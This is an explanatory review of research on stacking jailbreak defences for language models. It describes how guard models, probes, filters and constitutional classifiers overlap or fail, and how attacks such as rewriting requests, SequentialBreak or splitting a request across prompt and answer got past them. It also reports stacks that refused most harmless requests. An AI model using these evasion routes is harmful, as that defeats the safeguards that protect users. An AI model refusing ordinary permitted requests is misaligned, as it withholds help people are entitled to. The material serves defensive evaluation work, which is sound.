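Much of the correlation comes from some behaviours being easier to elicit than others, which is the varying difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among the fifteen pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also fitted a statistical model in which layers fail independently on any given behaviour. In that model, difficulty alone produces a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

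These shares don't carry over to other models. On Llama-2, where the undefended attack succeeded only about 15% of the time, adjusting for difficulty removed 34% of the correlation. The three control correlations there varied too widely, from 0.17 to 0.50, to serve as a baseline for any pair. The Llama-2 results therefore don't confirm the Vicuna result, although they seemed to after two runs, when the control correlation was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it.

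Finding no correlation beyond the control does not show that the layers fail independently. At a correlation of 0.62, two layers fail together often enough to give much less protection than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates, whatever the cause.

This result would also be expected even if the mechanisms shared no blind spots, because most of these layers did nothing against the genetic search. Attacking a model through a layer that never blocks is the same as attacking the undefended model, so two such layers should correlate about as strongly as two undefended runs do. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how two effective layers would behave. The guard model was effective, but it let through only 9 of 300 attempts, which is too few to estimate a correlation. The voting layer was partly effective. Its correlations with the other layers are the lowest of the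 fifteen pairs, at 0.49 to 0.55, but repeated runs against it agreed with each other at only 0.42, so much of the difference could be noise.

A modest shared weakness could also have gone unnoticed, because with 100 behaviours the typical 95% interval around a pair's correlation in one run is 0.34 wide. Grading errors probably don't change the conclusion. When the grader graded identical answers again, its result changed 4.7% of the time. One of the two researchers also relabelled 618 answers by hand, most of them hard cases, without seeing the grader's results. With those labels, the control correlation was 0.594 and no pair had a higher one.

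### Do two layers fail on the same prompt?

In a deployed stack, every layer handles the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared the layers on a shared set of prompts. They collected the final prompts from eight genetic searches, one against each layer and one against undefended Vicuna, and ran all 800 prompts through every layer.

The improbable-text filter and the early probe correlated perfectly, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both returned Vicuna's own answer every time. The odd-token filter blocked 7 prompts and the middle probe blocked 30, so their correlations with the undefended model were 0.98 and 0.94. Four of the seven layers therefore had almost no effect on these prompts. Without the undefended model for comparison, a tester could easily have concluded that four different mechanisms share one large blind spot.

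The control accounts for nearly all the pairwise figures. For 18 of the 21 pairs, the correlation between the two layers is within 0.04 of the smaller of their correlations with the undefended model. The other three pairs are those formed from the guard model, the priming prompt and the voting layer, which changed a large share of the answers. Their correlations are lower than this estimate, but by at most 0.055. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this comparison only once, so they can't say how much the figures would vary between runs.

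The layers blocked more prompts on Llama-2, but a developer who chose between the middle probe and the odd-token filter by counting blocked prompts would pick the wrong one. Although the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, its correlation with the undefended model was still 0.965, because almost all of those prompts would have failed anyway. The odd-token filter blocked only 295, but its correlation fell to 0.520, so it was stopping prompts that would have worked.

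### What gets through the assembled stack?

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the genetic search against whole stacks. They compared each stack's attack success rate with a prediction from its parts, the share of behaviours for which the attack had beaten every layer separately. The last column of the table applies the corrected independence prediction to their single-layer rates. This prediction counts the undefended model's own resistance only once.

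| Stack on Vicuna | Measured | Predicted from parts | Best layer alone | Corrected independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Six layers, no guard model | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% | 64% |
| Both surface filters | 72.3% | 65% | 72.0% | 72% |
| Both probes | 74.7% | 67% | 72.7% | 74% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 75.7% | 67% | 73.0% | 74% |
| Odd-token filter and voting layer | 65.7% | 59% | 64.7% | 65% |

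Only 7 of 300 attempts got through the full stack, against 9 for the guard model alone, which is too few for the comparison to be useful. Without the guard model, attacks got through 57.3% of the time, ten percentage points more than predicted from testing each layer separately. For the four pairs of layers, the rate was 7 to 9 points higher than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that estimates based on separate tests overstate how well a stack works, and they attribute this to interactions between layers that such tests can't detect.

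Luck in the search may explain the gap without any interactions between layers. Because the search depends partly on luck, two runs against the same undefended model succeed on somewhat different behaviours. Each run succeeds on 74% of behaviours, and the correlation between runs is 0.62, so both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%. Someone who treated those two runs as two layers would predict that a stack with no defences lowers attack success by 7 points, which is about the size of the gap for the pairs. Similarly, under the difficulty model that Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted, six undefended runs would all succeed on slightly under half of the behaviours, close to the 47.3% they predicted for six layers.

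Their practical advice still holds, because in the November tests, predictions based on the individual layers were too low for every stack that let through enough attacks for a useful comparison. But the gap between predicted and actual results is only weak evidence that the layers interfere with each other.

The six layers together let through 57.3% of attempts (95% interval 51% to 62%), compared with the 64% predicted by the corrected independence formula. On these figures the layers add up, and perhaps do a little better than that. The formula is only a rough comparison here, because two of the layers alter the model instead of blocking attempts. One plausible reason the layers did better than predicted is that a prompt has to satisfy every layer's conditions at once, which makes a successful one harder to find. The total protection is still small, since more than half of the attempts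 get through.

None of the four pairs stopped more attacks than its stronger layer alone, so a developer who deployed any of them would get no measurable protection from the second layer. In each pair, at least one layer stopped almost nothing, so the pair would stop practically the same share of attacks whether its layers added up or overlapped completely. The results therefore can't show which would happen with better layers.

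On Llama-2, stacking the six layers worked no better than using the best one, the priming prompt, alone. Attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against the full stack and 5.3% against the priming prompt, a difference of three attempts in 300.

In the August version, the estimate from separate tests had been far too pessimistic, whereas in November it was too optimistic. The August tests of the same six kinds of layer predicted a 19% success rate, but a direct attack on the stack succeeded on none of the 100 behaviours because the search never found a prompt that passed all six. The thresholds changed between versions. The odd-token filter alone let through 35% of attacks in August but 74% in November, after Alotaibi and Ahmed had recalibrated it on outside prompts. They had also changed how they seeded the search.

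### Why did the stack refuse so many harmless requests?

The seven-layer stack on Vicuna refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests, while its layers tested separately had refused 60 between them. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests for excessive refusal, while the separate layers had refused 90% between them.

Removing the guard model made little difference. The remaining six layers refused 82 of the 100 requests when stacked, compared with 56 that at least one of them refused when used alone. Four of the six are filters and probes that check the original prompt, so stacking should not change their results. That fits Alotaibi and Ahmed's view that the priming prompt and the voting layer together cause the additional refusals.

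The priming prompt and the voting layer could together make the model refuse a harmless question that sounds slightly suspicious. With only the priming prompt, the model leans towards refusing but still answers. With only the voting layer, it receives four garbled copies of the question and answers most of them. With both, the model already leans towards refusing and also has to interpret misspelt text, so it may refuse enough copies to change the result of the vote. This is an inference, because Alotaibi and Ahmed report no test of these two layers alone on harmless requests. They also suggest that the probes were reading activations that the other layers had already altered, but that is hard to reconcile with their description of the stack, in which the probes act first.

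With the priming prompt alone, Vicuna refused 39% of the matched harmless requests and 86% of the OR-Bench prompts, yet the prompt made no difference to the genetic search. Testing on ordinary instructions can also underestimate how often a defence blocks harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed had calibrated the middle probe to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The early probe was partly detecting topic, since it distinguished two harmless collections of text from each other better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

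On Llama-2, the seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless prompts. A program that refused everything would have scored the same, so we can learn little from this result about how well the layers work together in a usable system. Without the added layers, Llama-2 refused half of the matched requests and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts.

### How much depends on the attacker?

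The guard model, the only layer that looked worth keeping, was weaker against the attacker model than against the genetic search. It cut the genetic search's success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, but the attacker model got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth as many tries. 55 attempts beat the guard model only with the attacker model, and 6 only with the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the kind of prompt each attack produces. The genetic search puts framing sentences around the request, and the guard model can recognise the result as a jailbreak. The attacker model rewrites the request itself until the guard model classes it as harmless.

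The guard model made little measurable difference to this attacker. With it in place, 81% of the attacker model's attempts fail, which they cite as evidence that it isn't useless, but 78% fail with no added layers.

The priming prompt shows the reverse pattern. It did nothing against the genetic search but held the attacker model to a 7% success rate, the lowest of any layer. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks would have kept one layer and discarded the other, depending on the attack. These results suggest the two layers could cover each other's weaknesses, but Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't attack them together, and both layers refuse many harmless requests. The attacker model might also get past the priming prompt if it had 720 tries instead of 24.

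The correlation result held up better. With the attacker model, pairs of undefended runs correlated at 0.30 on average, and only one of the fifteen pairs of layers that excluded the guard model exceeded that, by 0.03. As before, this result mostly concerns layers that had little effect on the attack.

### Can the voting layer make an attack easier?

Attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 50% of the time through the voting layer and 15% of the time against the undefended model, so the safety measure at first appeared to make attacks more successful.

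Most of the difference comes from the prompts. The search against the voting layer had to find prompts that still worked after random changes to their characters, and such prompts were stronger in general. Of the 100 prompts from one run of that search, 42% succeeded when Alotaibi and Ahmed gave them to the undefended model, and 53% succeeded with the voting layer in place. Of the prompts from the search against the undefended model, 15% succeeded without the layer and 17% with it.

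That leaves a possible harm of 11 percentage points on one set of prompts, where 23 behaviours succeeded only with the voting layer and 12 only without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The voting layer may weaken the model's own refusals. The voting method, proposed in *SmoothLLM* (2023), relies on the fact that attacks using gibberish strings break easily. Some ways of changing 10% of a string's characters cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. But a model's tendency to refuse can be fragile too. If the altered characters disrupt the refusal more than the attack, most altered copies of the prompt produce a harmful answer and the voting layer passes one of them on. In the separate searches, undefended Llama-2 refused 70 of 100 prompts, while Llama-2 with the voting layer refused only 4. These counts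 fit this explanation, but Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the prompts in the two groups also differed, which may account for some of the gap.

The voting layer still stopped every prompt with a ready-made gibberish string on Llama-2. On Vicuna, it also helped against fluent prompts. It lowered the success rate from 76% to 54% for prompts from the undefended search. If the harm on Llama-2 is real, the same layer can protect one model and weaken another.

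### Do newer models give the same result?

Vicuna and Llama-2 are small and old by 2026 standards, and every attack in the study took place within a single exchange. Current systems have much stronger refusal training, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's method is least informative for such systems, because correlations between failures are hard to estimate when there are few failures.

Yang measured the overlap with newer models, though for a different task. Five layers judged whether an agent's proposed action was dangerous, and the test used 560 actions that they were supposed to block. Four of the layers were AI judges, one recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three from Anthropic's Claude family. The fifth was a set of 174 hand-written rules that match patterns in the text of a command. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers.

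The judges tended to miss the same dangerous actions, but the rules and the judges mostly missed different ones. The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If those misses were independent, both would miss 1.4%, and the actual figure was 1.3%. Using judges from different companies didn't reduce the overlap between judges. DeepSeek's judge overlapped with the others about as much as the Claude judges overlapped with each other. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a related result for filters. A probe's scores correlate less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores do with each other.

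A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it added to a stack. Yang tested every stack of three judges and counted how many more dangerous actions a fourth layer caught, treating a referral to a human as a miss. Summed over the four possible stacks, the rule layer caught 86 more and a fourth judge caught 22, although the two had almost the same miss rate alone. Yang then added rules for cloud computing, which lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The total stayed at 86 because the new rules caught none of the actions that both the three-judge stacks and the original rules had missed.

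Yang doesn't claim that the rules and judges fail independently. To pass the stricter test, a pairing of the rules with a judge had to show that the odds of one layer missing an action changed by no more than a factor of two when the other layer missed it. None of the four pairings passed after correction for multiple tests. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from about a threefold decrease in the odds to a tenfold increase. All four pairings passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it as evidence of independence because two judges that clearly failed together also passed.

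The separation between the rules and the judges also weakened on harder material. Yang ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from another research team, and every layer missed most of them. The misses of the rules and each judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. An attacker who knows the rules can also write a command that matches none of them, leaving only the judges to catch it.

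## How much does stacking input and output filters reduce successful attacks?

Only one filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack stopped most of the attacks that reached it, so their results couldn't show how two good filters perform together. Luo and Han tested many such combinations in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September 2026). Their study covers 19 attacks and 15 defences of three kinds: guards that screen the prompt, modifications to the prompt, and guards that screen the answer.

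Luo and Han first ran the attacks against six models with no added layers, and kept five attacks that worked well and differed in kind. Two attach a string found by automated search on other models, and one of these also uses a template. A third sets rules for how the answer must be worded. SequentialBreak places the request inside a longer, harmless-looking task, and ReNeLLM uses a language model to reword and disguise the request.

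They then put layers around Vicuna, the weakly defended model from Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, and GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. With no added layers, every attack succeeded on at least 91 of 100 harmful requests. Each attack had 5 to 80 tries at each request, depending on its type, and a request counted as jailbroken if any try succeeded. A layer's score is the average percentage by which it lowers attack success across the five attacks and two models.

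### Two, three and four output guards

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are guard models that read the prompt and the answer together. Compared with the undefended model, Llama Guard 3 cut attack success by 67.0% and WildGuard cut it by 70.8%, so they missed 33.0% and 29.2% of the attacks that beat the undefended model. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 9.6% of those attacks (33.0% × 29.2%), a cut of 90.4%. This calculation doesn't count the model's own refusals twice, because both percentages include only attacks it failed to refuse. The measured cut for the pair was 83.7%, smaller than independence would predict.

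| Output guards | Measured cut | Cut if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 81.4% | 90.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| Those three and YuFeng-XGuard | 87.6% | 97.3% |

On these figures the guards overlap, so stacking them blocks fewer attacks than it would if they failed independently. This shortfall is larger for three or four guards than for either pair. Three guards let through 13.3% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, about four times the 3.2% expected under independence.

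The comparison is rough because each score averages results from very different attacks. The next table gives the attack success rate as a share of the rate without guards, again averaged over the two models.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String with template | 5.0% | 18.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| String alone | 16.0% | 18.2% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
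| Rules for the answer | 3.8% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| SequentialBreak | 97.0% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 43.0% | 39.3% | 16.9% | 10.8% |
| Average | 33.0% | 29.2% | 16.4% | 16.3% |

Multiplying separately for each attack predicts a cut of 83.6% for the pair, almost exactly what Luo and Han measured. For three guards, it predicts 87.4%, and the measured cut was 86.7%. So nearly all of the shortfall comes from attacks varying in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. SequentialBreak is hard for every guard to stop, and against three guards it still succeeded on 53 of 100 requests on Vicuna and 51 on GPT-3.5. An attacker who used only SequentialBreak would face a cut of 48%, not 86.7%.

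The close match for the pair is partly luck, since the guards together did worse than predicted on three attacks and better on two. The scoring may explain the better results. A request counts as getting past Llama Guard or WildGuard alone if any of up to 80 tries does, but a single try has to get past both guards to beat the pair. Multiplying the guards' separate rates can therefore overestimate how often attacks beat the pair.

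The guards overlap more when single tries are counted. Luo and Han made 1,500 tries on Vicuna with the template-and-string attack. Based on each guard's separate rate, fewer than two tries should have beaten both if the guards failed independently, but about 11 did. Some of these successes may be grading errors. Luo and Han's automated grader agreed with their own labels on 90% of the answers they checked from defended models, so a success rate below 1% could consist largely of such errors. Some of the benchmark's requests may also fall outside what either guard was built to block, in which case both would let them through.

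### Does it help to put guards at both ends?

Screening the prompt as well as the answer helped more than adding a third output guard. Two input guards, Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, cut attack success by 82.3%. Adding Llama Guard and WildGuard on the output raised the reduction to 94.6%, compared with the 97.1% expected if the two pairs failed independently. The largest stack that Luo and Han recommend also includes GuardReasoner and a *self-reminder*, which wraps the user's prompt in a short text telling the model to answer responsibly. That stack cut attack success by 97.4%, compared with the 98.1% expected under independence.

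Most of the benefit of adding output guards came from blocking ReNeLLM attacks. ReNeLLM succeeded on about half of the requests with the input guards alone, and adding the output guards reduced that to 4%. The input and output guards probably complement each other here because disguising a request does less to hide a harmful answer. Adding the output guards didn't help against SequentialBreak on Vicuna, where the attack succeeded on 19% of requests with the input guards alone and 20% with both pairs.

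A filter for improbable text cut attack success by 19.2%, and Prompt Guard 2 cut it by 54.0%. If the two input guards worked independently, together they would cut it by 62.8%, but they cut it by 69.6%. The filter stopped almost every prompt in the attack that uses a string alone, where Prompt Guard was weak, and did almost nothing against other attacks. However, the pair lowered the quality score for ordinary answers by 9.1%, compared with 0.8% for Prompt Guard alone.

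Differences of two or three percentage points in these results mean little. The template-and-string attack never succeeded with the two input guards in place, but succeeded on 3% of requests after Luo and Han added the output guards. Because the output guards only block, they can't have caused this increase.

Adding the self-reminder to Llama Guard and WildGuard left the reduction in successful attacks at 83.7%. It seemed to help more in the largest stack, where it raised the reduction from 95.9% to 97.4%, but the effect varied by attack. SequentialBreak's success rate fell from 19% to 5% on Vicuna and from 15% to 6% on GPT-3.5, while ReNeLLM's rose from 1% to 5% on Vicuna and from 1% to 7% on GPT-3.5. Luo and Han warn that changing the prompt may affect how an output guard behaves, which might explain ReNeLLM's rise, though the rise could also be variation between runs.

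All of these reductions would probably be smaller against a determined attacker. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on undefended models and did not adapt them to the guards. They acknowledge that choosing attacks this way could miss some that work well against a particular defence.

### The order of two prompt modifications

If two guards check the same text and either can block it, their order doesn't affect security. Order can matter for prompt modifications, because the second one changes text that the first has already modified.

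Luo and Han tried two modifications in both orders. The self-reminder alone cut attack success by 18.1%, and *in-context defence*, which adds ten examples of refusals to the prompt, cut it by 12.1%. Together they cut it by 21.9% when the reminder was applied first and by 30.5% when the examples were. If the two worked independently, the combined cut would be 28.0%, so they overlap in the first order and slightly more than add up in the second.

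About two-thirds of the difference comes from the template-and-string attack on GPT-3.5, which succeeded on 78% of requests when the reminder came first and on 22% when the examples did. Without that result, the cuts would be 21.9% and 25.2%. But the effect in that case is too large to be noise. Each modification alone left more than 80% of single tries successful, while the two together left 38% in one order and 3% in the other. On Vicuna, the corresponding figures were 63% and 51%.

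Luo and Han don't explain the effect. The reminder may work better when it surrounds both the examples and the request than when the examples sit outside it. The safer order also lowered the quality score of ordinary answers more, by 13.9% instead of 9.7%, so part of its advantage may come from making the model more reluctant in general. Luo and Han report both orders for only this pair.

### What the stacks cost

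Luo and Han measured usefulness by having a language model compare answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model, and recording how often the protected model won. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Llama Guard lowered the win rate by 4.1% and WildGuard by 6.8%, but the two together lowered it by 7.4% rather than the sum of 10.9%, because the guards' mistakes on harmless requests overlap too. Adding the third output guard brought the loss to 8.9%.

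The stack recommended for security lost 9.2% of the win rate, and the one recommended for usefulness lost 7.8%. The security stack needs guard models with 43 billion parameters in total and added about two seconds to an average answer on Luo and Han's hardware, compared with half a second for the usefulness stack. Two other stacks scored higher than 97.4%, at 97.9% and 98.2%, but lost more than 14% of the win rate.

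Luo and Han then tested three stacks on newer small models, using 200 harmful requests, most of which were not among the original 100. They measured false refusals on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Without added layers, the models refused none of these prompts.

| Stack | Model | Cut in attack success | False refusals | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input guards, self-reminder, three output guards | GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0% | 7.6% | +1.4% |
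| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.3% | 8.0% | −0.5% |
| Input guards, two output guards | GPT-5.4-mini | 92.3% | 8.0% | −1.9% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.1% | 7.2% | −2.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the input | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.4% | 1.2% | −6.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.8% | 1.2% | −10.1% |

The 92.3% average understates how well the second stack did on GPT-5.4-mini, where only three successes remained across all five attacks. The attack that uses only a string had succeeded on just four of the 200 requests against the undefended model, so its one remaining success counts as a 75% cut and lowers the average by five points. On Gemini, SequentialBreak was again the remaining weakness, succeeding on 16.5% of requests even against the largest stack.

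The stack with the fewest false refusals also lowered the win rate the most, so a developer who checked only borderline prompts would choose it without seeing that drop. Luo and Han say that the prompts the larger stacks refused were extreme cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card.

They left out the strongest commercial models because attacks on them almost never succeeded in pilot runs. Anthropic's work on its own classifiers is the best source of evidence about how filters on stronger models perform against attackers who adapt.

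### Anthropic's separate input and output filters

Anthropic trains these filters, called *constitutional classifiers*, on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model writes example prompts and answers of both kinds, and the developers add reworded, translated and jailbroken versions. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

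Sharma and colleagues estimated what each layer of their first system contributed by replaying a sample of prompts that paid testers had written to break it. A version of Claude with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, an input filter to 2%, and an output filter to 0.5%. (The starting figure is low because many testers had altered the questions so much, to get past the filters, that even an unprotected model gave little harmful detail.)

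The output filter therefore stopped about three-quarters of what the other layers missed. Sharma and colleagues don't report how it did without the input filter, so we can't tell whether the two add up or overlap. The prototype was also far too cautious to sell, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone and used 23.7% more compute. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that testers in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against this version, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field.

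### One classifier for the whole exchange

In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, after further testing had found attacks that exploited the separation between the filters. Some scattered a harmful request across an otherwise harmless prompt, and others got the model to write its answer in terms that only the prompt explained. The input filter couldn't check the answer, and the output filter couldn't interpret the answer's terms without the prompt. A veto rule doesn't help in such cases, because neither filter has enough information to detect the attack.

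These attacks make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The researchers worried about this gap because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

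To fix this, they replaced both filters with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and the answer together as the model writes. They counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the separate filters (0.01871 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.00885 per thousand).

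The rate is less than half as high, but it is based on only two discoveries. If the systems had been equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Besides reading the whole exchange, the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output filter and cost 50% more to run than both old filters together, so some of the improvement may come from using a better model to check the answers. Missing context is still a convincing explanation for the old system's higher rate, because the attacks that prompted the change relied on the filters lacking that context.

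### A probe as a second opinion

Cunningham and colleagues also built a probe on the protected model's activations. In their worked example with open models, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion.

The probe has to score every token of an unfinished answer, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two conversations open in the same harmless way and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training pushes the probe to give the opening an intermediate score. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the positions where the average was highest. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score, and one odd token isn't enough to trigger it.

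They compared pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, after setting each system to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real user conversations. The probe paired with a small external classifier did better than either alone, and better than that classifier paired with a second, smaller one. The lower correlation between probe and classifier scores described earlier may be part of the reason.

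The result can't be explained only by how different the classifiers are, because the probe also beat the smaller external classifier when each worked alone. The correlation covers scores on all the attack attempts, and two classifiers can rank attempts differently but still miss the same few. Nobody had designed these attacks to beat the combination. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

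### Veto, average or cascade?

Luo and Han's guards work by veto, whereas Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of the probe and the classifier. Suppose the veto rule blocks an exchange when either score exceeds 3, and the averaging rule blocks it when the average exceeds 2. Only the averaging rule would block an exchange that scores 2.5 on both. Only the veto rule would block one that scores 4 and −1, because the low score pulls the average down to 1.5. Averaging takes into account how confident each classifier is, which a veto discards, but it also lets an attacker offset a high score on one classifier by driving the other score very low.

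In a simple cascade, the system blocks an exchange only if a classifier that uses little compute flags it and a second, more compute-intensive classifier also flags it. Under a veto, either classifier can block the exchange alone. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent. Under a veto, the pair misses 1% of attacks and refuses 1.99% of harmless requests, while in a cascade it misses 19% and refuses 0.01%.

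A cascade therefore makes sense only if the first stage flags freely. If it flags 10% of harmless requests but misses only 1% of attacks, the cascade misses 10.9% of attacks and refuses 0.1% of harmless requests, and the more compute-intensive classifier reads only about a tenth of the traffic. Because the cascade refuses so few harmless requests, the developer can make the second stage stricter. Anthropic compares the cascade to passing a customer's request up to a manager instead of turning it down.

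Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade used two exchange classifiers. The first was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but a newer and more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of three by itself.

The final system combines a cascade with averaging. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to an external classifier. For those, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. A high probe score therefore still counts in the second decision, whereas a simple cascade would discard it.

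### How did the complete systems do?

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

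The clearest result is the reduction in computing power. The final system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without affecting what users received, and would have refused 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but its rebuilt version of the old filters refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The security ranking is much less certain. One discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is worse than the old filters' measured rate. That calculation also assumes the attempts were independent, which they weren't, because testers often send many queries while developing one attack.

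The tests also changed from one system to the next. The separate filters protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, increased the payments for universal attacks, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. The extra help and money should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which counts in favour of the later systems, but the new questions might have been harder or easier than the ones they replaced.

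No tester in the bounty programme got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in close to full detail. But according to a footnote in the paper, a few outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. Paid testers had missed this weakness in more than half a million queries, so it is only limited reassurance that testers found no universal jailbreak in the smaller test of the final system.

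### What has happened to deployed classifiers since?

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's deployed classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a classifier that judges one exchange at a time is hard to defend against this kind of attack. It also found the models' own refusals much easier to get past than the classifiers.

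Anthropic has since used broader filters. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

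Researchers at Amazon soon found a technique that bypassed these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure applies only to that technique.

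The biology classifier was broader still, and at launch it blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no attack success rate for either version.

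Broad filters can make a model much less useful to some people even if most users rarely notice them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. (A session contains many requests, so this can't be compared with the 0.05% of traffic that the earlier system refused.) The effect on science questions was much larger. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests that triggered the safeguards. Anthropic says that the classifiers for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, flag fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

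## Do safety measures built into the model strengthen one another?

Safety measures inside the model all alter the same computation, so they can interact in more ways than two filters can. Xu and colleagues found that one such measure, *fine-tuning* (training a finished model further), is among the most widespread defences against jailbreaks, partly because it adds almost no computation to each answer.

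### Refusing more, or telling harm apart

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, distinguish two effects that an internal measure can have. A *safety shift* makes the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. *Harm discrimination* makes it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To measure the two effects, they asked a model whether it would comply with or refuse each request, and calculated two numbers from the probability it gave to refusing.

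- *Mean Shift* is the average refusal probability with the measure in place, minus the average without it. Harmful and harmless requests each get their own figure.
- *Distance Change* is the distance between the refusal probabilities for harmful requests and those for harmless ones with the measure in place, minus the same distance without it. The distance can be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and largest if they don't overlap.

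Suppose a model refuses harmful requests with an average probability of 0.4 and harmless ones with an average probability of 0.1. A measure that raises these to 0.7 and 0.4 has a Mean Shift of 0.3 for both groups but leaves the gap between them at 0.3. A measure that changes them to 0.6 and 0.05 shifts both averages less but widens the gap to 0.55.

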